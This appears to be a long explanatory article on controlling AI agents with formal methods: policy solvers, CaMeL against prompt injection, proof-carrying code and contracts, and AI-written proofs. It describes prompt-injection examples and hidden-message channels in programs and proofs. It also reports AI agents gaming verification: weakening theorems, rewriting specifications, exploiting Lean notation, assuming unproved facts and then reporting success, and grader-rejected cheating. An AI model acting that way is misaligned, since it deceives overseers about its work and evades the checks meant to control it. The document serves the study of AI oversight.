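A Cedar tool can also analyze a whole set of policies by translating them into logical formulas for an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a formula true. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes comparing an old set with a new one by using the solver to search for a request that one set allows and the other refuses. If the solver finds that none exists, the two sets are equivalent. In an example from Cutler and colleagues, a rewritten rule should only stop interns from creating to-do lists, but the solver finds that it also stops them from seeing the lists they own. Such analyses take 75 milliseconds on average. An operator could use this comparison to check that an AI's tidied-up version of a policy leaves everyone's permissions unchanged.

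But Cedar evaluates each request separately, so a policy that allows the report to go to GitHub allows both uploads in the inventory example. Cedar policies can refer to a file's attributes, so Cedar could deny the second upload if another program kept an accurate Sensitive label on the report. Keeping that label accurate is the hard part, and Cedar's proofs don't cover it.

Amazon's Dogwood extends Cedar with rules about past actions, such as "do not upload a file that was copied from the inventory". Sistla and colleagues point out that such a rule must list every route the data might take. With m kinds of copying action, a chain of j copies can happen in m^j ways. Covering chains of up to four copies with three kinds of action therefore takes 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120 patterns, and a chain of five copies matches none of them. A simpler rule could block every file written after the agent read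 the inventory, but it would also block a report made from a public template. Tether needs only one rule because a label summarises the relevant history.

### Plans written before the data arrives

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a defence against prompt injection, in which text in an email or web page gets an agent to follow an attacker's instructions. It splits the agent between two language models. One sees the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but never the data. It writes the whole plan as a Python program. The other reads the untrusted data but has no tools. For a request to summarise some notes for Julie, the plan might be:

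```
notes   = read_file("meeting notes")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this", notes)
send_email("Julie", summary)
```

The plan exists before anything opens the notes, so no text in the notes can add a second email. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) call this control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent makes only tool calls already in the plan, and only trusted information determines the plan. They derive the property from CaMeL's design, assuming that the request and the tool descriptions are trustworthy. The notes can still distort the summary, and if the plan contains an `if`, they may determine which branch runs. CaMeL therefore also tracks where each value came from and can check each tool call against a policy before running it, for instance to avoid emailing private data to someone who has no right to read it.

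The guarantee is weak if the plan lets untrusted data determine which tools the agent calls. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports two runs, without policy checks, in which the user had asked the agent to follow the instructions in a file. The planning model wrote a loop with a branch for every tool, so the file's contents could select any of them. The guarantee also does not extend to groups of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues prove, under mild assumptions, that if one agent can call another and some tool returns untrusted data, there is always a user request for which untrusted data influences the plan, even if CaMeL protects each agent. This happens because one agent's data can become part of the next agent's instructions. Their fix is to pass data between agents separately from instructions.

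People disagree about how much CaMeL costs in completed tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that it keeps "comparable task performance", but later tests found a larger loss:

- Peters-Gill and colleagues tried it with five models on 112 industrial tasks, each shared among several agents. Protecting every agent with CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. They had no data policies switched on.
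- *SecureClaw* (2026), which proposes a rival defence, ran an adapted version of CaMeL on the benchmark AgentDojo. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, against 59 for SecureClaw.
- *The LLMbda Calculus* found that CaMeL blocked every attack with its policy checks on, but completed far fewer tasks. With the checks off, 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against one model.

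Part of this drawback comes from the design, because the planning model has to write the code that handles a tool's output before seeing any of it. The model therefore needs an exact description of the output's format, and it can't change its plan if the data is unexpected. Stronger models seem to handle this better.

CaMeL also depends on each tool's behavior being known. It can follow a value from `read_file` to `send_email`, but a single shell command may move data between files in ways the plan doesn't specify. Sistla and colleagues developed Tether for this case.

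### Asking a solver before each action

*Provably Secure Agent Guardrail* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) treats the AI model itself as the attacker and assumes it may be more intelligent than people. The paper's framework turns each action into logical constraints, which an SMT solver checks against fixed safety rules. The model is a transition system like Moon and Varshney's, where a function δ gives a single next state, δ(s, a), for each state s and action a. The framework rejects any action whose next state would break a rule, so if the starting state obeys the rules, every state the agent can reach does too.

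Suppose a rule limits an agent's transfers to 1,000 dollars a day, and it has already sent 800. If it tries to send 300 more, the constraints are:

```
total before = 800
total after  = total before + 300
total after  ≤ 1000
```

No value of "total after" satisfies all three, so the framework blocks the transfer. Splitting it into three transfers of 100 doesn't help, because the state keeps the running total. This kind of conflict is an ordinary contradiction between an action and a rule, though Wu and colleagues call it a "logical paradox".

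The guarantee requires that the agent can act only through the monitor and can't alter the solver, the rules or the translation into logic. It also requires δ to describe accurately what actions do. In the experiments, no attack succeeded, the framework blocked no legitimate action, and the core calculation took 0.44 milliseconds on average. The experiments covered only two scenarios, a series of bank transfers and an attempt to take data out of a simulated company.

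δ is simple arithmetic for a bank transfer, but nobody can write it down in advance for "run this Python script", because it depends on everything the script might do. Tether runs the script in a disposable layer and looks at the result, so it doesn't need to predict δ, but this requires trusting the tracing.

### When nobody is sure of a label

In practice, a label may be a classifier's guess about whether a file contains personal data, and a redaction tool may miss some of what it should remove. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate an upper limit on the probability that an action breaks the policy. The monitor blocks the action if this limit reaches a chosen threshold.

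In their example, an agent redacts file a, combines the result with file b, and sends the combination to an outside company. File a is sensitive with probability 0.9, file b with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1. The message leaks something if a is sensitive and the redaction fails, or if b is sensitive. If the three events are independent, the calculation is:

```
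a leaks:            0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09
a or b leaks:       0.09 + 0.2 − (0.09 × 0.2) = 0.272
```

But the events may be connected. The tool may fail exactly on the kind of data that a contains, and b may be sensitive only in cases where a doesn't leak. The worst case is:

```
a leaks:            at most min(0.9, 0.1) = 0.1
a or b leaks:       at most 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3
```

With a threshold of 30%, a monitor that assumes independence sends the message, and one that allows for the worst case blocks it. The gap between their estimates can be much larger. If an agent runs the same redaction tool twice on the same file, assuming independence lowers the estimated failure rate from 0.1 to 0.01, although the tool will probably miss the same thing both times.

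Finding the exact worst case for n facts means checking all 2^n combinations of true and false. Solko-Breslin and colleagues use an approximation that tracks only single facts and pairs of facts, which keeps the problem small enough to solve while the agent waits. They prove that its answer is never below the true worst case, so it may block more than the exact calculation would, but never less. The proof assumes that each command has a known effect on labels, such as "copy" or "redact", that the individual probabilities are right, and that an attacker can't influence when the tools fail. The last assumption is hard to satisfy, because an attacker who controls the wording of a document can often choose wording that a classifier gets wrong.

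On 197 recorded runs of shell commands and 377 of other agent tasks, the method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk was too high, and at least 98% of the actions it blocked were in fact too risky. It took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average. These tests measured how closely the approximation matched the exact calculation, not how many real leaks it prevented. They used randomly generated classifier and redaction probabilities and excluded runs too complex to solve exactly.

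Long runs are a harder problem because each time an agent merges files of uncertain sensitivity, their risks add up in the worst case. Solko-Breslin and colleagues acknowledge that the upper limit on the merged data's risk can reach 1 even if every file is very unlikely to be sensitive. The monitor then blocks every transmission of the merged data, whatever the threshold.

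## Can an AI be required to prove its own programs and actions safe?

Tether and the solver-based guardrail determine whether an action is acceptable, so they can enforce only rules that a program can decide while the agent waits. A monitor could instead reject every program or action that comes without a proof of its safety. The AI would then do the difficult reasoning needed to produce the proof, and the monitor would only have to check it.

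This helps because a proof is usually much easier to check than to find. Hoare's proof about his division program has twelve lines. If each line had ten plausible continuations, a blind search might take 10^12 attempts, while a checker would only have to read twelve lines. A cleverer author needs fewer attempts, but every proof must pass the same check. In the Lean theorem prover, a small program called the kernel checks proofs. Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, think this division between a trusted kernel and untrusted proofs suits AI-assisted mathematics well. Programmers have also written several independent kernels for Lean, and the Lean team (2026) pointed out in a talk that disagreements between them expose bugs that a single kernel would miss.

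### Code that arrives with a proof

Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, proposed that an operating-system kernel could safely run a stranger's code if the code came with a proof. In 1997 Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, set out the general method:

1. The recipient publishes a safety policy. It states which operations the code may perform, under what conditions, and what each side must guarantee when it calls the other.
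2. The author writes the code, derives from it the statement to prove, called the verification condition, and attaches a proof.
3. The recipient derives the verification condition again, from the code and its own policy, and checks that the attached proof establishes it.
4. If the proof passes, the recipient runs the code as often as it likes without further checks.

Necula and Lee tried this on packet filters, small programs that tell the kernel which network packets an application wants. A filter runs inside the kernel, where a stray memory access can do serious damage. Suppose the kernel promises that r1 holds a packet's address and r2 its length, and the policy lets the filter read address r1 + i only if 0 ≤ i < r2. This invented filter reads the byte at position 12:

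```
1.  if r2 ≤ 12, go to line 4
2.  r0 := the byte at address r1 + 12
3.  return r0
4.  return 0
```

The recipient goes through the code and collects the conditions that the policy imposes. Only line 2 reads memory, and the program reaches it only if r2 > 12. The verification condition is therefore:

```
for all r1 and r2:   if r2 > 12, then 0 ≤ 12 and 12 < r2
```

This condition is easy to prove. If someone deletes line 1, the recipient derives a different condition, that 12 < r2 for every r2. That is false for short packets, so no proof of it exists. If someone changes line 4 to return 1, the old proof still works and the filter still reads only permitted addresses. It may select the wrong packets, but the policy doesn't cover packet selection. Necula calls such code tamper-proof because any change is either detected or harmless under the policy.

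If the code has a loop, the author also supplies an invariant. The recipient doesn't have to trust the invariant, because the verification condition requires a proof of it too. A bad invariant only makes the proof fail. An author who can't prove a program safe may change the program, for instance by adding a test like the one in line 1.

Necula's filters, handwritten in assembly language, ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in a widely used interpreted language that checked memory accesses at run time. But he doubted that his way of generating proofs would scale to programs of realistic size, and put more hope in compilers that produce a proof as they translate a program.

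The proof checker can be tiny. Necula wrote that a naive version takes only a couple of pages of code. But the recipient must also trust the program that derives the verification condition, because a bug there could lead the recipient to check a valid proof of the wrong statement. In a later system from Cedilla Systems, this program had 23,000 lines of C.

The newsletter post *Proof-Carrying Code in the Matrix* suggests using proof-carrying code when AI agents share programs with one another. An agent could then run a stranger's program without knowing whether a careful engineer or a hostile AI wrote it.

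### A box that releases only proved programs

In *Proofs, Not Prayers*, Max von Hippel wants AI-written software to be used only if the AI proves it safe. An AI asked for a calculator app, for example, would have to prove that the app has no vulnerabilities or unintended behaviours. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro have made a much broader proposal along these lines.

In 2025 Quinn Dougherty and colleagues built a small prototype, which they call formal confinement. The user writes a precondition and a postcondition, and the AI replies with a program and a proof of the resulting Hoare triple. The prototype releases the program only if the Lean proof checker accepts the proof.

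Suppose a user wants the larger of two numbers, a and b, and writes this postcondition:

```
m ≥ a  and  m ≥ b
```

Suppose a program must return the larger of two numbers, a and b, but the specification for its result m requires only `m >= a and m >= b`. A program can satisfy this by always adding a million to the larger number, or by encoding a message in the last digits of m. Adding `m = a or m = b` leaves only one correct value of m for each input, so the AI can no longer send a message through the result. It can still choose between many programs that compute that result, and a person who reads the code might find a message in its variable names. The AI also writes the proof, which could carry a message too, so the box should pass it only to the checker.

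The prototype meets Lampson's rules for confinement almost automatically because its programs are in Imp, a toy language used in teaching. Imp has variables, arithmetic, conditions and loops, but no files, network connections or clock, so a program can't leak data by locking a file or sending a message. Some of Lampson's subtler channels remain, though. An Imp program may take longer for some inputs than for others, and anyone who can time it may learn something about them. In a practical language, each feature that Imp lacks would need its own rules and proofs.

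Dougherty and colleagues also measured what they call the verification burden, the ratio of tokens used for the proof to tokens used for the program. It ranged from 1.5 to 4.2, so a model that uses 1,000 tokens to write a program would use another 1,500 to 4,200 on the proof. That would be a modest amount of extra work for software that controls payments. But the figures come from toy programs, and real ones have to deal with pointers, parallel execution and libraries that have no specification. According to an attendee's notes on a talk about formal confinement, iter.ca's *Toronto AI Safety Meetup* (2025), the method didn't work well with the frontier models of that time.

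Von Hippel acknowledges that the approach is more expensive than having no safety system and helps only with properties that people can state and prove. It won't stop a model from teaching someone to make a chemical weapon.

### A proof for every action

In Necula's scheme, the recipient checks a whole program before running it. An agent arranging a trip decides what to do next after each reply, so there is no complete program to check at the start. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) therefore requires a separate proof for each call the agent makes to a tool. The agent runs inside an enclosure called the Airlock, which holds the money and documents the contract protects. The Airlock carries out a call only if it accepts the proof.

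In their main example, a family hires a travel agency's AI agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The contract has three rules that must hold at every moment:

- The agent commits at most 2,000 euros to the trip, including fees.
- The passport goes only to the designated consulate.
- Every hotel the agent books has a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10.

The Airlock also holds a 300-euro fee, which it pays to the agency when the agent proves that all three nights are booked and the visa has been granted. The family doesn't have to approve the payment, so they can't withhold it unfairly. If the visa is refused or 30 days pass, the Airlock returns the fee to the family.

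Each tool comes with a model that lists every state the system might pass through during a call. This includes states in the middle of the call and changes caused by other people. From the contract and the model, the Airlock derives what the agent has to prove, called the obligation:

```
for every state s that fits what the agent can see and obeys the contract:
    the model allows at least one state s′ during the call, and
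    every state s′ that the model allows obeys the contract
```

The agent may not see everything, so it has to prove the call safe for every hidden state consistent with what it sees. The second line rules out calls the model doesn't cover. Without it, such a call would satisfy the third line because there would be no s′ to check, much as an empty list of tool calls satisfied the useless safety condition in Moon and Varshney's experiment.

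Suppose the agent has committed 900 euros and wants to book another night for up to 900. During the call, the total is either still 900 or already 1,800. If the agent then wants to spend 300 more, the total is either 1,800 or 2,100:

```
900 committed,  book for 900:     900 ≤ 2000 and 1800 ≤ 2000    true, provable
1800 committed, book for 300:     1800 ≤ 2000 and 2100 ≤ 2000   false, no proof
```

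The agent could still book a room for up to 200 euros. However intelligent it is, it can't prove the second statement unless the proof checker is faulty.

The same check stops an agent with bad motives. In an example session from Ciliberto and colleagues, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission but has no recorded rating. The agent then requests a rating, which is only 5. Later, an email tells the agent to send the passport to a stranger's address. The booking and the attempt to send the passport both fail because their obligations are false. The Airlock doesn't have to detect the commission or identify the email as an attack.

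The Airlock has to write the proof obligation itself, because an agent that could write it, or change the notation that defines its terms, could prove something trivial instead. Ciliberto and colleagues report that AI agents have already exploited changes in notation on a Lean submission system. Reservoir's *SafeVerify* guards against similar tricks by comparing submitted Lean code with the recipient's specification.

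### Keeping the contract between calls

Some rules can be broken while the agent does nothing. For example, an agent might run cloud jobs on a budget of 100 dollars. The jobs cost up to 2 dollars a minute, and shutting them down can take 5 minutes. A monitor that only blocks new jobs once the bill reaches 100 dollars acts too late, because the running jobs could add another 10 dollars before they shut down. Schneider's monitors had a similar difficulty with the printer, because time keeps passing after a program is halted.

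In Proof-Carrying Contracts, the Airlock has a control routine that runs between calls. It can wait, correct the state or end the contract. For the cloud jobs, the rule that must always hold includes enough money for a shutdown:

```
bill + (rate × shutdown time) ≤ budget
```

If the control routine checks once a minute, it can wait another minute only if the budget covers both that minute and the shutdown. Here the bill plus 2 × (1 + 5) must be at most 100, so the routine starts the shutdown once the bill exceeds 88 dollars. Before starting more jobs, an agent must prove that the higher rate still leaves enough for a shutdown.

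The state may also change while the agent is writing its proof, so the agent specifies a maximum number of runs of the control routine and proves that the call is safe after any number of runs up to that limit. If the proof arrives too late, the request expires. Each accepted proof permits only one call.

Ciliberto and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the contract's rules hold from the moment it starts until it closes, for any agent and any sequence of requests. They prove this by induction over the calls and the runs of the control routine. They also provide a version of the theory in Lean.

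The guarantee doesn't ensure that the agent does a good job. After two nights at 900 euros each, it has only 200 left for the third. If no suitable room is that cheap, the trip fails even though the agent has broken no rule. The family gets its 300 euros back, but the example contract provides for no refund of the 1,800 committed to hotels. A family worried about this could add a rule that the agent may book only rooms it can cancel for free.

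### What has to be true outside the proof

The guarantee covers the real bank account only if the Airlock's records match it. Ciliberto and colleagues work through a payment ledger that achieves this. The Airlock records the maximum price of each booking before it asks the payment provider to authorise the payment. The provider must then refuse any charge above that maximum. Together these conditions give:

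```
amount charged ≤ limit set by the provider ≤ amount recorded in the ledger
total recorded in the ledger ≤ 2000
```

So the total charged can't exceed 2,000 euros, even if some charges arrive after the contract ends. The Airlock has to record each payment before the receipt arrives. Otherwise, an agent could make two bookings of 1,200 euros before either receipt came, because the ledger would still show zero when it made the second one.

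The Airlock's designers can verify the code that writes the ledger, but they can't prove that the payment provider will respect its limits. If the provider lets hotels charge 5% extra, the ledger has to record 945 euros for a 900-euro booking. A digital signature can show that a confirmation came from the booking service, but not that the hotel will keep the room. The tool models have to include these possibilities or rely on someone's promise that they won't happen. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest recording who is responsible for each promise and what happens if it fails.

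Hotel ratings raise a different problem, because no formula defines a good hotel. The family and the agency therefore appoint an expert, in this example a particular AI model with a fixed prompt, whose verdict counts as the truth under the contract. The Airlock stores each rating, so the agent can't get a better one by asking again about the same hotel with the same evidence.

If the agent can choose the evidence, though, it may submit different photographs and get a new rating each time. If each new set gives a bad hotel an independent 10% chance of scoring at least 7, the chance that at least one of 20 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88%. Ciliberto and colleagues recommend limiting repeated attempts and testing the expert on misleading examples. Even then, the proof shows only that the rating was at least 7, and a hotel may have written its description to get that score.

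The agent must also have no other way to act. If it knew the family's card number and could reach a hotel's website directly, it could spend another 1,000 euros while the ledger still showed 900. Including such payments in the tool models would preserve the contract but prevent the agent from doing anything useful, because the models would then allow the budget to be exceeded during any call, and the agent couldn't prove any call safe. Ciliberto and colleagues instead keep the agent in a sandbox where it has no access to the Airlock's passwords and can reach only its model provider over the network.

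The exception for the model provider may matter because, if the agent's model runs on another company's servers, that company receives everything the agent sees. In the example, the Airlock hides the passport's contents from the agent, so they don't reach the provider this way, but the travel plans do. The contract has to either treat the provider as a permitted recipient or require the model to run somewhere more private.

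As in containment verification, none of these assumptions requires the agent to be honest, but the agent may look for one that is false.

### Is a proof worth more than a fixed rule?

A simpler system could enforce the hotel budget with a fixed rule, such as a limit of 600 euros for each of the three nights, which keeps the total to at most 1,800. The rule's author does the reasoning once, and the agent doesn't have to prove anything. But the rule would reject a first night at 900 euros followed by two at 500, although these cost only 1,900 in total. An agent that proves each booking safe can choose this plan.

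Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their obligation is the least restrictive safe test, given the tool models and what the agent can see. No other test that admits only safe calls can accept a call that theirs rejects. An agent could also reuse a proof that a fixed rule is safe and write new proofs only for exceptions, but an exception can make the fixed rule unsafe. In the hotel example, the rule of 600 euros per night is no longer safe after a night at 900, because 900 + 600 + 600 is 2,100.

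For this budget, however, it is easy to write a better fixed rule that adds up the bookings so far and rejects any new one that would bring the total above 2,000 euros. This rule allows exactly the same spending as the proofs do, and the solver-based guardrail already enforced a daily limit in much the same way. Most of the proofs in the travel example use `decide`, a Lean command that computes whether a statement is true, and the Airlock could do that computation itself. Proofs become valuable when a rule is clear but no quick computation can apply it to every case.

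Suppose an agent maintains a company's software and may replace a function only if it proves that the new version gives the same result for every input. No program can decide this for every pair of functions, but an agent may be able to prove it for a particular pair. For example, it might try to replace a loop that adds the numbers from 1 to n with the formula n × (n + 1) / 2. If the formal model of the program uses unlimited integers, a short induction proves that the two versions agree. If it uses signed 32-bit integers, which go up to about 2.1 billion, they don't always agree. For n = 50,000, the correct sum of 1,250,025,000 fits within that limit, but the formula first computes n × (n + 1), which is about 2.5 billion and does not fit. Tests with small numbers would miss this bug, but the agent would be unable to prove that the versions agree and so could not make the replacement.

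A general shell command is much harder, because the agent would need a proof about the script it wants to run. This is Necula's original problem, with the added difficulty that someone has to write a mathematical model of the scripting language and make sure that the real interpreter follows it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest making the work more manageable with reusable modules. Each module would contain the tools for a job such as payments, along with models of those tools and proofs about them. A travel contract could then combine a payment module with a booking module, as long as using one doesn't have effects that the other's proofs rule out.

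Ciliberto and colleagues report no experiments, so the effort needed to produce a proof for each action is unknown. They want future tests to measure how long agents take to find proofs, how many requests expire and how much useful work gets done, so that a system can't score well by rejecting everything.

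## Can AI write the proofs, and can they be trusted?

Requiring an AI to prove its programs safe only helps if it can find the proofs. This was still doubtful for large programs in February 2026, when de Moura (2026) published *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* He described a 100,000-line C compiler that Anthropic had built with AI agents in two weeks for under $20,000, and wrote that AI could "not yet" prove the compiler correct. By September, AI agents had written correctness proofs for another compiler and for an entire operating-system kernel.

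### What the benchmarks ask for

*AlgoVeri* (2026) divides a verified program into three parts: the implementation, the specification and the proof artifacts, which never run but convince the verifier. In Hoare's division program these are the loop, the postcondition and the invariant. A benchmark can supply some of the parts and ask for the rest, and *P³* (2026) sorts the main benchmarks this way. DafnyBench, from 2024, supplies the code and the specification and asks only for the proof. Later benchmarks ask for more:

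- VERINA has 189 small problems in Lean. According to *VERINA* (2025), it can test each part separately or ask for all three from a description in English.
- CLEVER has 161 problems, also in Lean. Thakur, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *CLEVER*, ask the model to write a specification without seeing the reference, which a person wrote, and then to prove the two equivalent. The model also writes a program and proves that it meets the reference.
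- VeriContest has 946 programming-contest problems in Rust. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026) describes separate tasks for the specification, the code and the proof.
- Vero has 43 whole code repositories. Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Vero*, supply 2,705 specifications and ask for all the code and all the proofs.

The table also includes an older VERINA result from *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) and a newer CLEVER result from *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026).

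| Benchmark | Who was tested | What they wrote | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | Nine models combined, 2025 | Code and proof | 25.4% |
| CLEVER | Original tests, 2025 | All three | 1 of 161 |
| CLEVER | Best of three agents, 2026 | All three | 59 of 161 |
| VeriContest | GPT-5.5, 2026 | Code only | 92.18% |
| VeriContest | GPT-5.5, 2026 | Proof only | 13.95% |
| Vero | GPT-5.5, 2026 | Code and proof | 27 of 43 repositories |

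The CLEVER result understates what the agents can do, because about half of the reference specifications were faulty. On problems with sound specifications, the best agent succeeded up to 96.2% of the time. The low VeriContest score for proofs comes from one model, and the paper that quotes it describes a way to solve the benchmark, so the score doesn't establish a limit.

Vero is the hardest test here and the closest to real software. GPT-5.5 proved 87.3% of the specifications but finished only 27 repositories, because a repository counts only if every specification is proved. The failures cluster in some repositories, where many specifications depend on the same few invariants and the agent never finds them. If each specification had an independent 87.3% chance of being proved, an agent would finish only about one in 5,000 repositories of average size, which is 63 specifications. The next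 best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, finished only 8 repositories, but it was often still writing proofs when it reached the 90-minute limit on each run.

### Large programs with AI-written proofs

xv6 is a small Unix-like operating system for teaching. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used the coding agent Claude Code to verify its kernel, which people had written without verification in mind. Their main theorem concerns what appears on the console. If the user types `echo hello world`, the system may print `hello world` or one of a few listed errors, and nothing else. The theorem allows for eight processor cores running at once and for power failures at any moment. It refers to the bytes of the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

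The theorem also covers unverified programs that the user runs in a sandbox. Such a program may print anything, but it can't corrupt the kernel, and it can't change a file unless it receives the file already open. An AI agent could be such a program. But the proofs don't cover noninterference, so they don't rule out one process leaking data to another.

In the xv6 project, people wrote the program and AI wrote the proofs. In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote both the code and the proofs for a collection of security software that includes encryption, VPN connections and a chat client. The agents used Ada/SPARK, a programming language designed for verification.

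| | xv6 kernel | Security software |
|---|---|---|
| AI wrote | The proofs | The proofs, and all the code except one module |
| Code | 6,657 lines | 77,700 lines |
| Proof | 1.6 million lines, including generated files | 49,280 separate conditions, nearly all proved by solvers |
| Human work | Two people over 102 days, 6,058 prompts | About 16 hours of supervision for three modules |
| AI cost | Under $3,000 in subscriptions, plus rented servers | 150 euros for the same three modules |
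| Not proved | That the system keeps making progress; secrecy between processes | That most modules compute the right result; security of the protocols |

If two people worked on all 102 days, the effort was about 0.6 person-years, compared with 11 for seL4's correctness proof. But the agents needed a lot of direction. Kaashoek and Zeldovich designed the framework and the main abstractions, and their prompts contained about three times as much text as their paper. Several times an agent worked for days on an approach that couldn't succeed, until the two men discarded its work and restarted with a more precise goal. The agents were better at maintaining the proofs. Recompiling the kernel moves its addresses and breaks many of the proofs, and an agent typically repaired them in 35 minutes.

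Philipp's figures are for a weaker kind of proof. Most of his modules are proved only to be free of run-time errors, such as overflowing a number or reading outside an array, so they could still encrypt a message incorrectly. For one module, FrodoKEM, he compares six hours of supervision with the about six weeks a junior developer needed for similar work, but he calls the comparison illustrative.

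Compilers have also progressed since de Moura's "not yet". In *Testing, Credible Compilation, and Verification in the Axon Verified Compiler*, Rinard (2026) describes supervising Claude Code for 34 days while it wrote a programming language, a compiler called Axon and the proofs. The parser and the part that prints the final assembly code remain unverified. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) reports that one expert, directing several agents, moved the verified C compiler CompCert from the theorem prover Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction, but the agents had the original proofs to follow.

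### Why the prover doesn't have to be trusted

As with Hoare's twelve lines, nobody needs to read the 1.6 million lines of proof as long as people choose the statement to be proved, the AI can't interfere with the proof checker, and the checker is sound, meaning it accepts only proofs of true statements. The same arrangement lets an AI keep changing a program safely. In *CompCert4Lean*, agents modified the compiler to make the programs it produces run faster, and every version still had to satisfy the same correctness theorem. Axon applies the idea to each compilation. Its optimisers are unverified, but each must supply a certificate that the optimised program behaves like the original, and a verified checker discards the optimisation if the certificate is inadequate.

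The arrangement fails if the statement being proved isn't what people wanted, if the AI can change it, or if the checker accepts something false. An AI trying to pass may well exploit such a weakness, because that can be easier than finding a proof. In Vero, about one in seven of GPT-5.5's remaining failures were attempts that the grader rejected as cheating.

### A specification that accepts wrong programs

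Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of numbers and writes this specification:

```
for all positions i < j in the output:   output[i] ≤ output[j]
```

A program that always returns the empty list satisfies a specification that requires only sorted output, because an empty list has no elements to be out of order. The proof takes one line, and any sound checker will accept it. The flaw is in the specification, which does not require the output to contain the same elements as the input.

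It's easy to get the repair wrong too. For the input [3, 1, 3], the correct output is [1, 3, 3]. Here is how four specifications treat three wrong outputs:

| Specification | [ ] | [1, 3] | [1, 1, 3] |
|---|---|---|---|
| In order | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
| In order, same set of values | Rejects | Accepts | Accepts |
| In order, same set of values, same length | Rejects | Rejects | Accepts |
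| In order, each value occurs equally often | Rejects | Rejects | Rejects |

Only the last specification requires sorting. The table is a small mutation test, in which someone deliberately makes correct results wrong and checks that the specification rejects them. VeriContest tests specifications this way, using a set of correct cases and a set of mutated ones. The method needs no proof, but it can detect only the mistakes that somebody thought to include, so the third specification would have looked correct if the table had lacked its third column.

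Real theorems have similar gaps. Lean's developers describe an AI that converted the compression library zlib to Lean and proved that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A compressor and decompressor that both leave every file unchanged would also satisfy that property. The AI's version also had to pass zlib's test suite.

A specification can also be impossible to satisfy, for example if it requires a number to be both above and below 10. This is less dangerous when an AI has to prove its program correct, since no program will pass. But on a benchmark like CLEVER, an AI can get credit for matching an impossible reference specification with an impossible one of its own, because any two impossible specifications are logically equivalent. Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a specification is impossible, and this exposed errors that human reviewers had missed.

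If a specification's precondition is impossible, every program passes. For example, "If the list has fewer than zero elements, the output is sorted" is true of any program. Moon and Varshney's condition on an empty list of tool calls was a less obvious case.

### How often are specifications wrong?

Sosso and colleagues had three AI agents check CLEVER for errors. The agents' reports, once merged and reviewed, listed errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications. The CLEVER team, which had chosen its problems carefully, checked all 80 findings and accepted them. An earlier study that tested the specifications automatically had flagged only 18.

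The agents' own specifications did better. This table shows how many of the 161 were a defensible reading of the English description:

| Model | Simple prompt | With guidelines and examples |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 147 (91.3%) | 157 (97.5%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 136 (84.5%) | 140 (87.0%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 121 (75.2%) | 123 (76.4%) |

These rates may be too favourable, because the agents themselves judged which specifications were valid, and Sosso and colleagues systematically inspected only Claude's work. The problems are also short functions with clear descriptions. For 13 further problems, the description allowed a reading that differed from the reference, though neither was wrong. An AI can't prove which reading was intended, so someone has to decide which one they meant.

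Philipp found two serious errors in code that had passed every proof. The SSH protocol, which people use to log in to remote computers, derives its keys by hashing several values in a fixed order, and the agent had swapped two of them. The initial handshake still worked because it doesn't use those keys, but the first encrypted message failed when the program connected to OpenSSH, a widely used implementation. In FrodoKEM, an encryption method meant to resist quantum computers, one routine was correct only for the smallest of several settings. Official test data for the larger settings exposed the mistake.

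The proofs missed both errors because no specification covered those properties. Ordinary tests found them, but only because the test data and OpenSSH came from other people. An agent that misreads a standard can write code, a specification and tests that all contain the same mistake.

### Statements that the AI changes

Rinard found that when Claude Code got stuck on a difficult proof, it sometimes weakened the theorem, added assumptions to it or left part of it unproved, and argued that this was acceptable. Kaashoek and Zeldovich's agents also rewrote the specifications of kernel functions to make the proofs easier. A finished proof limits the harm from this, because if a function's specification is too weak, the proofs of the functions that call it can't be completed. Only the top-level theorem lacks this check, because no other proof relies on it.

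The remedy is to keep the agent from changing the statement it has to prove. *Maestro* (2026), a system of cooperating agents, tells its coding agent not to change the specification or theorem and marks the places it may edit. Kaashoek and Zeldovich put each function's specification in a separate file, which made it clearer to the agents what they should leave alone. Both methods rely on the agent to comply. Vero's grader enforces the restriction by copying only the text from the permitted places into a fresh version of the repository and discarding every other change.

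Even if the theorem's text is locked, an agent could deliver a program that the theorem doesn't cover. Lean's `implemented_by` instruction makes the compiler use a different function from the one the proofs describe. An agent could therefore prove a theorem about a correct sorting function and deliver a program that always returns the empty list. Maestro forbids this instruction. Vero checks for its misuse with fixed rules and a language model, though the language model might miss a new trick.

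### Assumptions that nobody proved

Most proof tools let an author assume a fact without proving it, which is useful in a half-finished proof. In Lean, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. In SPARK, `pragma Assume` makes the prover accept a fact. Philipp's agent used `pragma Assume` to bypass conditions it couldn't prove and then reported success. After he forbade this, the agent excluded parts of the code from proof. Some code, such as network access, has to be excluded, so he couldn't ban exclusions automatically and relied on human review.

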